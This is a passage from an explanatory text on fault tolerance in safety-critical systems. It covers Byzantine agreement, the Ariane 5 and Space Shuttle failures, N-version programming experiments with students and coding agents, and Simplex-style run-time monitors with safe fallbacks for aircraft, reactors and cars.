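Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments like this one, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results, and they cite an earlier paper for a rigorous version. They also show that requiring only approximate agreement doesn't help. If one of three generals is a traitor, the two loyal ones can't even be guaranteed to attack within ten minutes of each other.

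### Four generals

A fourth general makes the problem solvable. Lamport, in a later note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, credits the four-processor algorithm to Shostak. It has three steps:

1. The commander sends an order to each of the three lieutenants.
2. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received.
3. Each lieutenant now has three reports, one from the commander and two from his colleagues, and obeys the majority. He counts a missing message as "retreat".

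The table shows two cases. In the first, the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but lieutenant 3 is a traitor who tells the others that he heard "retreat". In the second, the commander is the traitor and tells lieutenant 2 to retreat and the others to attack.

| Traitor | Lieutenant | From commander | From colleagues | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 3 | 1 | Attack | Attack, retreat | Attack |
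| Lieutenant 3 | 2 | Attack | Attack, retreat | Attack |
| Commander | 1 | Attack | Retreat, attack | Attack |
| Commander | 2 | Retreat | Attack, attack | Attack |
| Commander | 3 | Attack | Attack, retreat | Attack |

When a lieutenant is the traitor, the other two each hold two true reports against one false one. When the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on what they heard, so they end up with the same three reports and reach the same majority, whatever the commander sent.

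The procedure guarantees agreement, but the lieutenants may agree on a bad order if it came from a treacherous commander. Four computers can likewise agree on a false altitude if it came from a faulty altimeter. An aircraft therefore needs several altimeters, and its computers have to run the procedure separately for each one before they choose a value.

Coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals. To see why six generals are not enough for two traitors, suppose a procedure worked for six. Three generals could use it by each playing the part of two of the six. One traitor among the three would then act as two among the six, which the procedure could handle. But three generals cannot cope with one traitor, so no such procedure for six can exist.

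Protecting against more faults takes more rounds and many more messages. The four generals exchange nine messages in two rounds to agree on one order. With seven generals and up to two traitors, the general form of the algorithm takes three rounds and 156 messages.

### What signatures change

The problem is hard because traitors can misreport what others told them. Unforgeable signatures prevent this. If a treacherous commander signs an order to attack for one lieutenant and an order to retreat for the other, the two lieutenants can exchange the orders and see his signature on both. They then know that he is the traitor, and both follow a rule fixed in advance, such as retreating. A treacherous lieutenant can't invent a different order, because he can't forge the commander's signature. With signed messages, the loyal generals can reach agreement however many traitors there are, although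 handling m traitors may still take m + 1 rounds of messages.

In a computer, a signature is a number that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. A broken part could produce the right number by chance, but this is extremely unlikely if the number is long enough. Stopping an intelligent attacker is harder and requires proper cryptography.

Engineers differ on whether to rely on signatures. *GeoShield* (2025), a design for control systems spread over several regions, gives every computer a pair of cryptographic keys because it has to allow for attackers controlling some of the machines. *IGOR*, a paper on spacecraft and aircraft computers by Loveless, Dreslinski and colleagues, reports that designers of safety-critical systems typically consider signatures insufficient to constrain a faulty device. Its own design uses no signatures, so that it is correct in every possible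 case rather than nearly every case.

### A cracked diode on the Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle had four main computers running in parallel. On 13 May 2008, while technicians were loading fuel for mission STS-124, computer 4 began to disagree with the other three. Three seconds later computer 2 disagreed with all the others, and the launch team had to stop the countdown. During troubleshooting the remaining two computers also disagreed, so no two of the four agreed, although NASA's *Test Stories* reports that all four were working perfectly.

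The fault was a crack in a diode, a component that lets current flow in one direction. The diode was in a unit that collected data from around the Shuttle and sent it to the computers. The crack shortened some of the electrical pulses that represented bits. The computers' receivers differed slightly in sensitivity, and the least sensitive one, in computer 4, was the first to miss the short pulses. As the crack widened, the pulses became even shorter, and the other receivers began to miss them one after another.

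Four computers are enough to tolerate one Byzantine fault. The Shuttle had the necessary hardware, but NASA found that the Shuttle's algorithms for handling faults were not correctly designed for this kind, so it was not protected. A laboratory incident about 25 years earlier had been a warning. A technician fitted the wrong resistors to the end of a data line, and the resulting reflections split the computers two against two.

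Airliners have had similar trouble. Authorities almost grounded one major type because of a series of incidents in its digital controls, according to the German research group RVS's summary of a 2003 paper by Kevin Driscoll and others.

Computers can disagree even when nothing is broken. Sensors rarely give exactly the same reading, so many systems take the middle of three values instead of looking for an exact match. Some also replace any reading that is too far from the last value they chose with zero. Suppose the limit is 10, and three healthy sensors read 109, about 100 and 91. Two computers sample the middle sensor at slightly different moments, and one gets 101.5 while the other gets 98.5. The first computer replaces the 91 with zero because it is 10.5 away from 101.5, and its middle value stays at 101.5. The second replaces the 109 because it is 10.5 away from 98.5. This leaves it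 with 98.5, 91 and 0, so its middle value becomes 91. NASA notes that this kind of disagreement can persist, and it comes entirely from logic that engineers added to tolerate an additional fault.

### Full protection or cheaper assumptions

The number of computers a designer needs depends on what a faulty one might do.

| What a faulty computer may do | Computers needed to survive one fault | To survive two |
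|---|---|---|
| Fall silent | 2 | 3 |
| Send the same wrong value to everyone | 3 | 5 |
| Send different values to different computers | 4 | 7 |

Full protection also takes time. Loveless and colleagues explain that a round of messages on a large spacecraft's network can last several milliseconds, and surviving f faults takes at least f + 1 rounds. Agreeing on the sensor data can take more than 10 milliseconds, and a command may take 1.5 to 2 times as long to arrive as it would from a single computer, which makes a vehicle harder to control. In their system, IGOR, each computer immediately starts calculating with every sensor's reading, on separate processor cores, and discards the unwanted results when agreement is complete. This requires more computing, but in tests with NASA's flight software framework it reduced the delay by a factor of up to 1.75.

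Sources disagree about how common full protection is. *Half a Century of Distributed Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Consensus* (2024), a survey, states that agreement protocols of the kind that suit flight computers were rarely implemented and mainly of academic interest until PBFT, a protocol for ordinary computer networks, appeared in 1999. Loveless and colleagues write that spacecraft and aircraft commonly use Byzantine fault tolerance, and cite more than a dozen works on such systems. Their paper is probably the better guide to aerospace practice, because it is about flight computers and the survey is a general history of the field.

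The alternative is to make the worst behaviour unlikely. In Orion, for example, each module falls silent whenever its paired processors disagree, so it should almost never send a wrong value. If that holds, each module belongs in the first row of the table, and one good module out of four is enough.

The designer then has to show how often the assumption fails. Suppose four computers each fail once in 10,000 hours, and the target is one catastrophe in a billion hours. If any failure outside the assumption would be catastrophic, no more than one failure in 400,000 can be of this kind. Demonstrating this is as hard as demonstrating a tiny β. Lamport and colleagues concluded that designers of systems needing extremely high reliability can't make such assumptions and must provide full protection. RVS is more practical. Because complete solutions use so many resources, designers will probably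 adopt incomplete ones, and they should study the particular system closely to decide which faults they can ignore.

Experiments on a data network called TTP/C show how that kind of analysis can miss an unexpected fault. Engineers designed the network for cars with electronic steering and brakes, and aerospace companies adopted it because it was cheap. Each chip on the network had a time slot for sending messages, and the chips kept a shared record of which chips were working. Researchers bombarded one chip with heavy ions. In some of the many thousands of runs, the damage made it transmit slightly too early. Chips with fast clocks accepted its messages and chips with slow clocks rejected them, so the network split into two groups that stopped communicating with each other.

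TTP/C responded to such a split by shutting down the chips in the smaller group. But the damaged chip was sometimes in the larger group, or rejoined after a restart, and kept dividing the network until the whole system failed. The network's clock synchronisation could have tolerated the bad timing by itself, but it failed because it depended on the common record, which could not tolerate it. Later chips have better protection against flipped bits, and a central guardian can block badly timed messages. The experiments showed that the fault could happen but not how often it would happen in service, because cars and aircraft don't meet radiation like that used in the laboratory.

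Even a complete Byzantine solution protects only against faults in a limited number of computers at a time. A design fault in a program that all four run can affect all of them at once, exceeding that limit.

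## Using different designs against design faults

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, swerved off course and broke up about 40 seconds after ignition. It carried two inertial reference units to measure its attitude and movement, one active and one running as a spare. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the units had identical hardware and software, and both shut down for the same reason. The spare shut down one 72-millisecond cycle before the active unit, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to.

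The software in each unit converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. This conversion was part of a calculation that served no purpose after lift-off. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, so the number grew too large. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

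The engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to limit the processor's workload and partly because they believed those three could not get too large. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board traced the shutdown rule to a habit of planning only for random hardware failures. Shutting down a broken part and switching to a spare makes sense, but here the rule shut down two healthy units. The European Space Agency announced in *Ariane 501* (1996) that it would stop the calculation at lift-off and no longer let the processor shut down after an error.

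A spare computer with different software might have saved the Ariane 5 rocket, for instance by using 32 bits for the number that overflowed. But the specification required the computer to shut down after an error, and it left out the rocket's trajectory. A second team working from the same specification would have started with both problems.

### Two ways to combine different programs

*Design diversity* is redundancy in which the parts have different designs. One common form for software is *N-version programming*, which Algirdas Avižienis and Liming Chen proposed in the 1970s:

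1. Several teams receive the same specification and do not discuss the work with each other.
2. Each team writes a complete program, perhaps in a different language.
3. In operation, all the programs run on the same inputs.
4. A voter compares their outputs and passes on the majority's answer.

The other common form, the *recovery block*, normally runs one program at a time:

1. The system saves its current state.
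2. The main program calculates a result.
3. An *acceptance test* checks whether the result is reasonable.
4. If the result fails the test, the system restores the saved state and runs an alternative program, whose result must pass the same test.

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) compares N-version programming to voting hardware and recovery blocks to standby spares. Like a standby system, a recovery block can only recover from failures it detects, and all its alternative versions depend on the same test to detect them. A square root is easy to check, because the test can multiply the answer by itself. For a command to an aircraft's elevator, the test may be able to reject only absurd values, so a plausible but wrong command will pass.

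Voting is also difficult because two correct programs can give different answers. In an example from Bishop (1995), *Review of Software Design Diversity*, two trains are approaching a junction. Stopping either one is equally safe, but the programs must agree on which to stop. Designers therefore add points where the programs compare intermediate results, but these points make the programs more alike.

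### Why separate teams fail together

The voting formula for hardware would also apply to programs if they failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee showed why programs written by separate teams should do worse than the formula predicts.

Consider everyone who might write the program, and let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose programs would fail on input x. This is the input's difficulty. Now choose two programmers at random. Neither influences the other, so the chance that both their programs fail on x is θ(x)². In operation the inputs vary, so the overall chance of a double failure is the average of θ² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

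P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the probability of a double failure under independence. The variance is zero only if every input that occurs is equally difficult. Otherwise, double failures are more common than they would be under independence, even though the teams never communicated.

Suppose that 99% of inputs are easy and every program handles them correctly. The other 1% are hard, and each one makes one program in ten fail. The average program then fails on one input in a thousand. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million. But they both fail on 1% × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times as often. When one program has failed, the input must be hard, so the chance that the second fails too is one in ten. Hard inputs make joint failures more likely, just as the shared power supply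 did for the two coolant pumps.

With three such programs, majority voting fails on about 2.8 inputs in ten thousand, 3.6 times less often than a single program. If the programs failed independently, voting would fail over 300 times less often than a single program. If more than half of all programs failed on the hard inputs, voting would fail more often than a single program, and adding more versions would make it fail even more often.

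Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended this theory in 1989. They pointed out that difficulty depends on how people work, so teams using different methods may find different inputs hard. With one program from each of two methods, A and B, the formula becomes

P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If method A makes one set of inputs hard and method B makes a completely different set hard, the two programs never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. This is the argument for *forced* diversity, in which a manager requires the teams to use different methods instead of hoping that they will. It works only if the methods lead to different mistakes.

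Bishop reports that both kinds of dependence appeared when researchers switched individual faults on and off in programs for a reactor protection system. Some pairs of faults never caused failures together, because one program's error always produced a 1 and the other's always a 0, so one of them was always right. Other pairs caused failures together far more often than independent faults would, although they had little in common, because the programs combined several conditions with an OR. If any condition is true, the output is true, so a mistake in another condition makes no difference. Mistakes in both programs therefore show up on the same inputs, those where all the other conditions are false. If the correct output is false for only one input in a hundred, two unrelated mistakes will cause failures together about a hundred times as often as independence predicts.

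### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of independence in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read up to 100 radar echoes, evaluate 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each also had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared all 241 results from each run with those of a reference program.

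Each program was reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, slightly less than 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. *Reliability via N-version programming?*, on the blog Shape of Code, says that about 127 inputs would be expected to make two or more programs fail if failures were independent. The excess was 100 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

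About half the faults involved two or more programs. For example, one condition depended on whether three points lay on a straight line. Some programmers checked only whether the angle at one point was zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct.

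Their result concerned one short program, and they claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than a calculation assuming independence predicts, not that it never works. The task may also have been unfavourable. Bishop notes that its specification contains many ORs, which could by themselves make coincident failures ten or a hundred times as common.

### The dispute with Avižienis

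Avižienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, attacked Knight and Leveson's experiment for years. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes their objections and answers them.

The critics mainly complained that the students had done casual classroom work, without the strict development process that N-version programming requires, and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier experiment by Kelly and Avižienis. They conceded that Kelly's inputs may have been unusually hard.

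The critics also cited their own experiment at UCLA, in which six teams used six languages and made very few identical mistakes. But the UCLA group had counted faults, which doesn't show whether the programs failed independently, because different faults can make programs fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson argued that the UCLA specification left little room for diversity, since it was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms.

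Knight and Leveson counted a voting system as failed whenever most of its programs were wrong. Joseph objected that the system gives a wrong answer only if most of the programs are wrong in the same way. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no majority gives no answer, which is also a failure. Who is right depends on whether the system has a safe state it can enter when there is no majority.

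The evidence favours Knight and Leveson's view that separately written programs don't fail independently. A NASA experiment with 20 programs, in which Kelly took part, also found dependent failures, and its development process resembled the one at UCLA. Knight and Leveson's critics may still have been right that a better process helps. Bishop describes a later flight-control experiment with stricter procedures and more testing, in which an average group of three programs was about 13 times as reliable as a single program. In the NASA experiment, a group of three was only four times as reliable. But the two experiments used different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the difference came from the process.

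### Coding agents repeat the experiment

For decades the cost of writing several programs limited the method to a few safety-critical systems. AI coding agents, which write, run and correct software from a description, have made additional versions cheap. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

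The programs again did not fail independently. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, when independence would predict 115. This comparison understates the problem, because about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences involve one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. Without that program, the prediction would be about 30, but the number observed would still be at least 419.

Ron and colleagues also tried every possible group of three programs. With majority voting, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They call their results the strongest evidence to date that the method is useful with coding agents, but much of the gain comes from the same bad program. Without it, a single program fails about 173 times on average, so voting removes roughly a quarter of the failures instead of two-thirds.

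Most of the remaining failures come from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may contain them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) lie on a circle of radius 13 but fit inside one of radius 5. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

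The worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs, and the number of coincident failures within each language was also 419. This suggests that the circle mistake causes nearly all of the coincident failures. If 18 of the 48 programs contain the mistake, they form a majority in 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups. If each of those groups failed on 419 inputs and the other groups never failed, the average over all groups would be 130.96. The measured average is 130.99. By this estimate, voting removed nearly all failures except those the programs shared, which it hardly reduced.

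In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated what majority voting would have achieved with the 1986 programs.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | about 127 | about 115 |
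| Average failures of one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures of three programs voting | about 37 | 131 |

The agents wrote better programs than the students, but groups of three worked less well because many of the agents made the same mistake. The two experiments used different random inputs, so their figures are not strictly comparable.

A single specification could be unusual. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs from twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems and discarded those that failed any of three basic tests. The remaining programs were fully correct 88% of the time on average, and voting raised this to 90% with three versions and 91% with five. These gains were 43% and 44% of those calculated for independent failures. When all the versions came from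 the same model, the share fell to 27% with three and 24% with five.

Changing the prompt made almost no difference, and mixing languages helped only a little. Mixing models helped more, especially when the models were strong. This result also matters when AI models judge one another's answers. Failures coincided most on edge cases such as the largest permitted input, as the theory of difficulty would suggest. Most of the twelve models were small or older, so the percentages may not hold for the best current ones. Nogueira and colleagues also calculated the gain expected if failures were independent as though all tests were equally hard, so part of the shortfall comes from differences in difficulty rather than identical mistakes.

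### Three versions or one better one

The software engineer Les Hatton argued in 1997 that three ordinary programs with a voter would be more reliable than one excellent program built for the same money, and that the advantage would grow as programs improved. Littlewood and colleagues checked this against the old experiments and found mixed evidence. In the 1986 data, voting reduced failures 19-fold, or 11-fold without the worst program. As they removed more of the bad programs, the gain became erratic but generally larger, as Hatton expected. The NASA data showed the opposite pattern, with voting reducing failures only twofold in the conditions where single programs were most reliable, but 12-fold and 64-fold in the two where they were least reliable. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that nobody can tell in advance which pattern a new project will follow.

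Bishop offers a simpler way to look at the choice, in which p is the chance that a team produces a program with no faults. The formula for three voting computers gives the chance that at least two of three programs are faultless. Three versions are no better than one at p = 0.5, but they cut the risk by a factor of more than three at 0.9 and about thirty at 0.99. This is pessimistic in one way, since two faulty programs may fail on different inputs. But it also assumes that the teams succeed or fail independently, and an error in the specification would affect them all. The calculation suggests that diversity helps most when each program is already very good, so a project that can't afford three careful teams should probably pay for one.

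Writing more programs from the same specification offers little protection against errors in the specification. In a German reactor experiment that Bishop describes, such errors made up 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 left after acceptance testing. This is a strong reason to spend the money elsewhere, perhaps on a second safety system that works in a different way. Canada's CANDU reactors have two different computer systems that trigger separate shutdown mechanisms, so the computers do not need to vote.

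Diversity is also more attractive when the system can enter a safe state whenever the designs disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg and turned them red if their results differed. Such a pair is dangerous only when both programs are wrong in the same way. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they kept disagreeing, because the crew could land safely without it.

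None of this supports a claim that a system will fail only once in a billion hours. *Modelling software design diversity*, a later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, found clear evidence of some improvement, but no agreement on its size and no easy way to evaluate a particular system. Testing can't confirm such a low failure rate because it would take far too long. Knight and Leveson said that N-version programming would not be their first choice for improving safety, and that they knew of no demonstration that it could guarantee aviation's target.

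Engineers can also use extra versions before a system enters service, by running them on the same inputs and investigating every disagreement. This method, called *back-to-back testing*, found 31 of 33 known faults in the reactor protection programs. It can reveal a mistake if just one program gives a different answer, whereas a voter needs a correct majority, but it can't reveal a mistake that every version shares. In the 2026 experiment, two programs with the circle mistake would have outvoted one without it in operation, but an engineer who saw them disagree in testing could have found and corrected the mistake. Now that agents can write additional versions cheaply, a project could spend most of its money on one good program and use the others to test it.

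## Adding a simple monitor and a safe fallback

Some useful parts of a system can't be verified. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of a pump that releases morphine when a hospital patient presses a button. Nobody can verify that the patient won't press it far too often, but a simple mechanism that refuses any dose above a fixed limit can keep the pump safe however the patient behaves.

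Sha does the same with two sorting programs, one fast but unverified and the other slow but proven correct. The fast program can rearrange the list but cannot add, remove or change anything in it. A verified checker then scans the result once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. This is a recovery block with a perfect acceptance test, so the answer is always right even if the fast program has many bugs.

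### The Simplex architecture

Flight control is harder because no simple test can tell whether a command to the elevators is correct. In Sha's *Simplex architecture*, the test is whether the aircraft could still recover after obeying the command. The architecture has three parts. A complex controller does the job well, but nobody has verified it. A simple controller does the job less well, but engineers can prove that it keeps the system safe from any state within a known range. A *run-time monitor* chooses between them, many times a second:

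1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts what state the system would be in at the next check if it obeyed.
3. If the simple controller could still recover from that state, the monitor passes the command on.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over.

A system that starts in a recoverable state stays in one, because the monitor accepts only commands that lead to another recoverable state. This holds whatever the complex controller does. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that engineers can therefore replace the complex controller without repeating the proof. It also warns that if the monitor returns control to the complex controller too soon, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which can wear out the machinery. Some designs therefore wait for a separate condition, such as a pilot's approval, before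 returning control.

The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement. Its normal control software is new and sophisticated, and its secondary controller uses control laws that had been in service on the 747 for over 25 years. According to Sha, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

### When a car must start braking

Suppose a self-driving car approaches a wall at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. The simple controller only brakes, slowing the car by 5 metres per second every second. Up to half a second passes before the brakes take hold, including the wait for the monitor's next check.

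The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres during the delay. Braking then takes four seconds at an average speed of 10 metres per second, which adds 40 metres. For speed v, delay t and deceleration a, the distance the car needs is

d = vt + v²/(2a) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres.

At this speed, a car 45 metres from the wall can no longer avoid a collision. The monitor must therefore act at 50 metres, while the simple controller can still stop the car.

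Now suppose the distance readings arrive 0.3 seconds late. When the monitor receives a reading of 50 metres, the car is really 44 metres away. It has 34 metres left when the brakes take hold, needs 40, and hits the wall at 28 km/h. The monitor and both controllers have worked as designed, but the calculation assumed a fresh reading. Other wrong assumptions have similar effects:

| Situation | Distance needed | Result if the monitor acts at 50 metres |
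|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 50 m | Stops at the wall |
| Readings arrive 0.3 seconds late | 56 m | Hits it at 28 km/h |
| Complex controller speeds up by 3 m/s² during the delay | 57 m | Hits it at 29 km/h |
| Wet road halves the braking | 90 m | Hits it at 51 km/h |

The designer can allow for late readings by adding six metres, but only if 0.3 seconds is the longest possible delay. If the delay has no limit, no distance is enough, so the monitor should check the age of each reading and brake if no fresh one arrives. A cautious setting also has a drawback, because a monitor set to 90 metres for wet roads will stop the car unnecessarily early on dry ones, 40 metres short of the wall.

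### Four conditions for success

A monitor and fallback can protect a system under four conditions:

1. The designers can express the danger in terms of something the system can measure.
2. The monitor detects the danger while recovery is still possible.
3. The system has a safe state that the simple controller can reach.
4. The fault that misleads the complex part does not also mislead or disable the monitor.

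Many dangers, including most of the harm that a general-purpose AI could do with words, are harder to measure than distance to a wall. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a monitor that measured the wrong thing. On 12 May 1997, American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300, went into a series of stalls. A monitor on the aircraft, working as specified, treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign that a data connection had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank in the middle of the recovery.

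An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London on 8 February 2005 failed the fourth condition. Two of its engines lost power because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one the system rated healthier sent the commands to the pumps. Both had faults, and the one rated healthier could not send anything. A separate device monitored for low fuel, but the warning computer discarded its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. The same flawed test of health had therefore stopped both the pumps and the warning. The crew landed at Amsterdam.

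Littlewood and Rushby suspect the designers silenced the separate device to avoid false alarms. The two researchers would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight.

### Reactors can stop, but aircraft must keep flying

Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has two protection systems, and either can shut the reactor down. The reactor still needs cooling after a shutdown, but the chain reaction has stopped, so the two systems don't have to coordinate a more complicated response. Cars and many robots can also use stopping as a fallback.

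An aircraft's fallback controller has to keep the aircraft flying. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that an aeroplane can circle in clear air and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit, but both manoeuvres need working controls, and the aeroplane will run out of fuel. On an airliner, a monitor can often only switch off a faulty subsystem, so another must be ready to take over. The simple controller therefore has to do much more on an aircraft than in a reactor, which makes it harder to keep simple.

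### The cost of false alarms

A monitor that runs constantly has many more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss a real danger. One that checks ten times a second makes about 315 million checks a year. If it is wrong once in a billion checks, it will raise a false alarm about every three years, which may be more often than the real danger arises. False alarms matter much more in a fighter jet than for lift doors, where people can take the stairs instead.

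The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is a run-time monitor for a human pilot. On the F-16, it continually predicts the path of a single recovery manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls level and pulls up hard. If that path is about to meet the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS pulled it up. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

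The system's requirements ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. To find out what would count as interference, researchers asked pilots to dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The researchers concluded that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot told them that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. Before the Air Force fitted it to operational jets, testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command.

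### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Sizewell B also prompted an argument about how much reliability a simple backup adds. Its primary protection system runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody could credibly claim that so much code was free of faults, so the requirement was that the system fail no more than once in a thousand times it is needed. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler, so it might have no design faults.

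As with separately written programs, multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities would be a mistake. Littlewood and Rushby found a different pair of numbers that can be multiplied. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails when it is needed. Let p_B be the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one situation in which it would fail. The argument, which leaves hardware breakdowns aside, is short:

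1. The system fails only if both channels fail.
2. If B is perfect it never fails, so a system failure requires that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B is either perfect or imperfect from the day it is built. A hard situation makes A more likely to fail, but it does not put a fault into B.
4. The two events are therefore independent, and the system's failure probability is at most p_A × p_B.

The result is an upper limit because it treats an imperfect B as failing every time A does. If A fails once in 10,000 times and B has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system fails at most once in a million times:

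1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

Engineers can estimate the first number by testing A in realistic conditions. The second is a judgement about one design, based on how simple it is, whether it has passed every test, and whether someone has proved that it meets a correct specification. A single failure in the final tests would refute the claim. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible, but admit nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities.

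One could also read p_B as the share of imperfect programs among all those that similar teams would produce by similar methods. An assessor would then have to examine about 300 such programs, and find every one perfect, to be 95% confident that the share is below one in 100. Ordinary methods produce a far higher share. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, at least 21 of the 27 programs were imperfect, even though the task was short.

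Burns and Littlewood's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* describes a possible design for a channel B that might never miss a deadline. The channel contains only the critical code, starts each task at a fixed time and never interrupts one task to run another. Engineers can then calculate the longest time each task could take instead of relying on measurements.

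The independence in step 3 also assumes that the assessors know both numbers. In practice they are uncertain, and one doubt may affect both channels. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood what the reactor needs, B's developers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for faults common to both channels, and suggest one in 100,000, a limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for such claims. The total in the example becomes

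1/100,000 + 1/1,000,000 = 0.000011,

or about one in 91,000. Reducing p_B to one in 10,000 would improve this only to about one in 100,000. As with the bridge that an earthquake could bring down, the shared cause sets the limit.

For aircraft, they replace the failure probability of A with a failure rate. If a subsystem fails once in a million hours and its monitor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being imperfect, undetected failures occur at most once in a billion hours, which is aviation's target. But any sensor that the subsystem and its monitor share adds its own failure rate to that figure, and every detected failure still leaves the aircraft without the subsystem.

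### Monitors for learned controllers

The same approach can limit a neural network trained to control a vehicle. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) says that formal verification of such networks works only for small problems over short periods, so it is impractical for complex spacecraft control. A monitor, however, can be built without understanding how the network works. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering with AI agents, European and US aviation guidance calls for independent verification of learned components, and a joint industry standard is still in preparation.

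*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer kind of monitor, tested in flight on an F-16 with a human pilot. The system, Guardrails, is designed to avoid an abrupt switch to the fallback. It mixes the pilot's command with a recovery manoeuvre and gives the manoeuvre more weight as the aircraft approaches a limit. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, it kept the aircraft within its limits on altitude, acceleration and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. Guardrails can also supervise an AI controller, but these flights did not test that.

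*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a Simplex system for mobile robots with several simple controllers. The system determines during operation which of them could recover from the current situation, which gives the complex controller more freedom than a single fallback would. The robots stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults, and also under a controller that had learned by imitating examples. These results support the design only for the kinds of fault the researchers thought to introduce.

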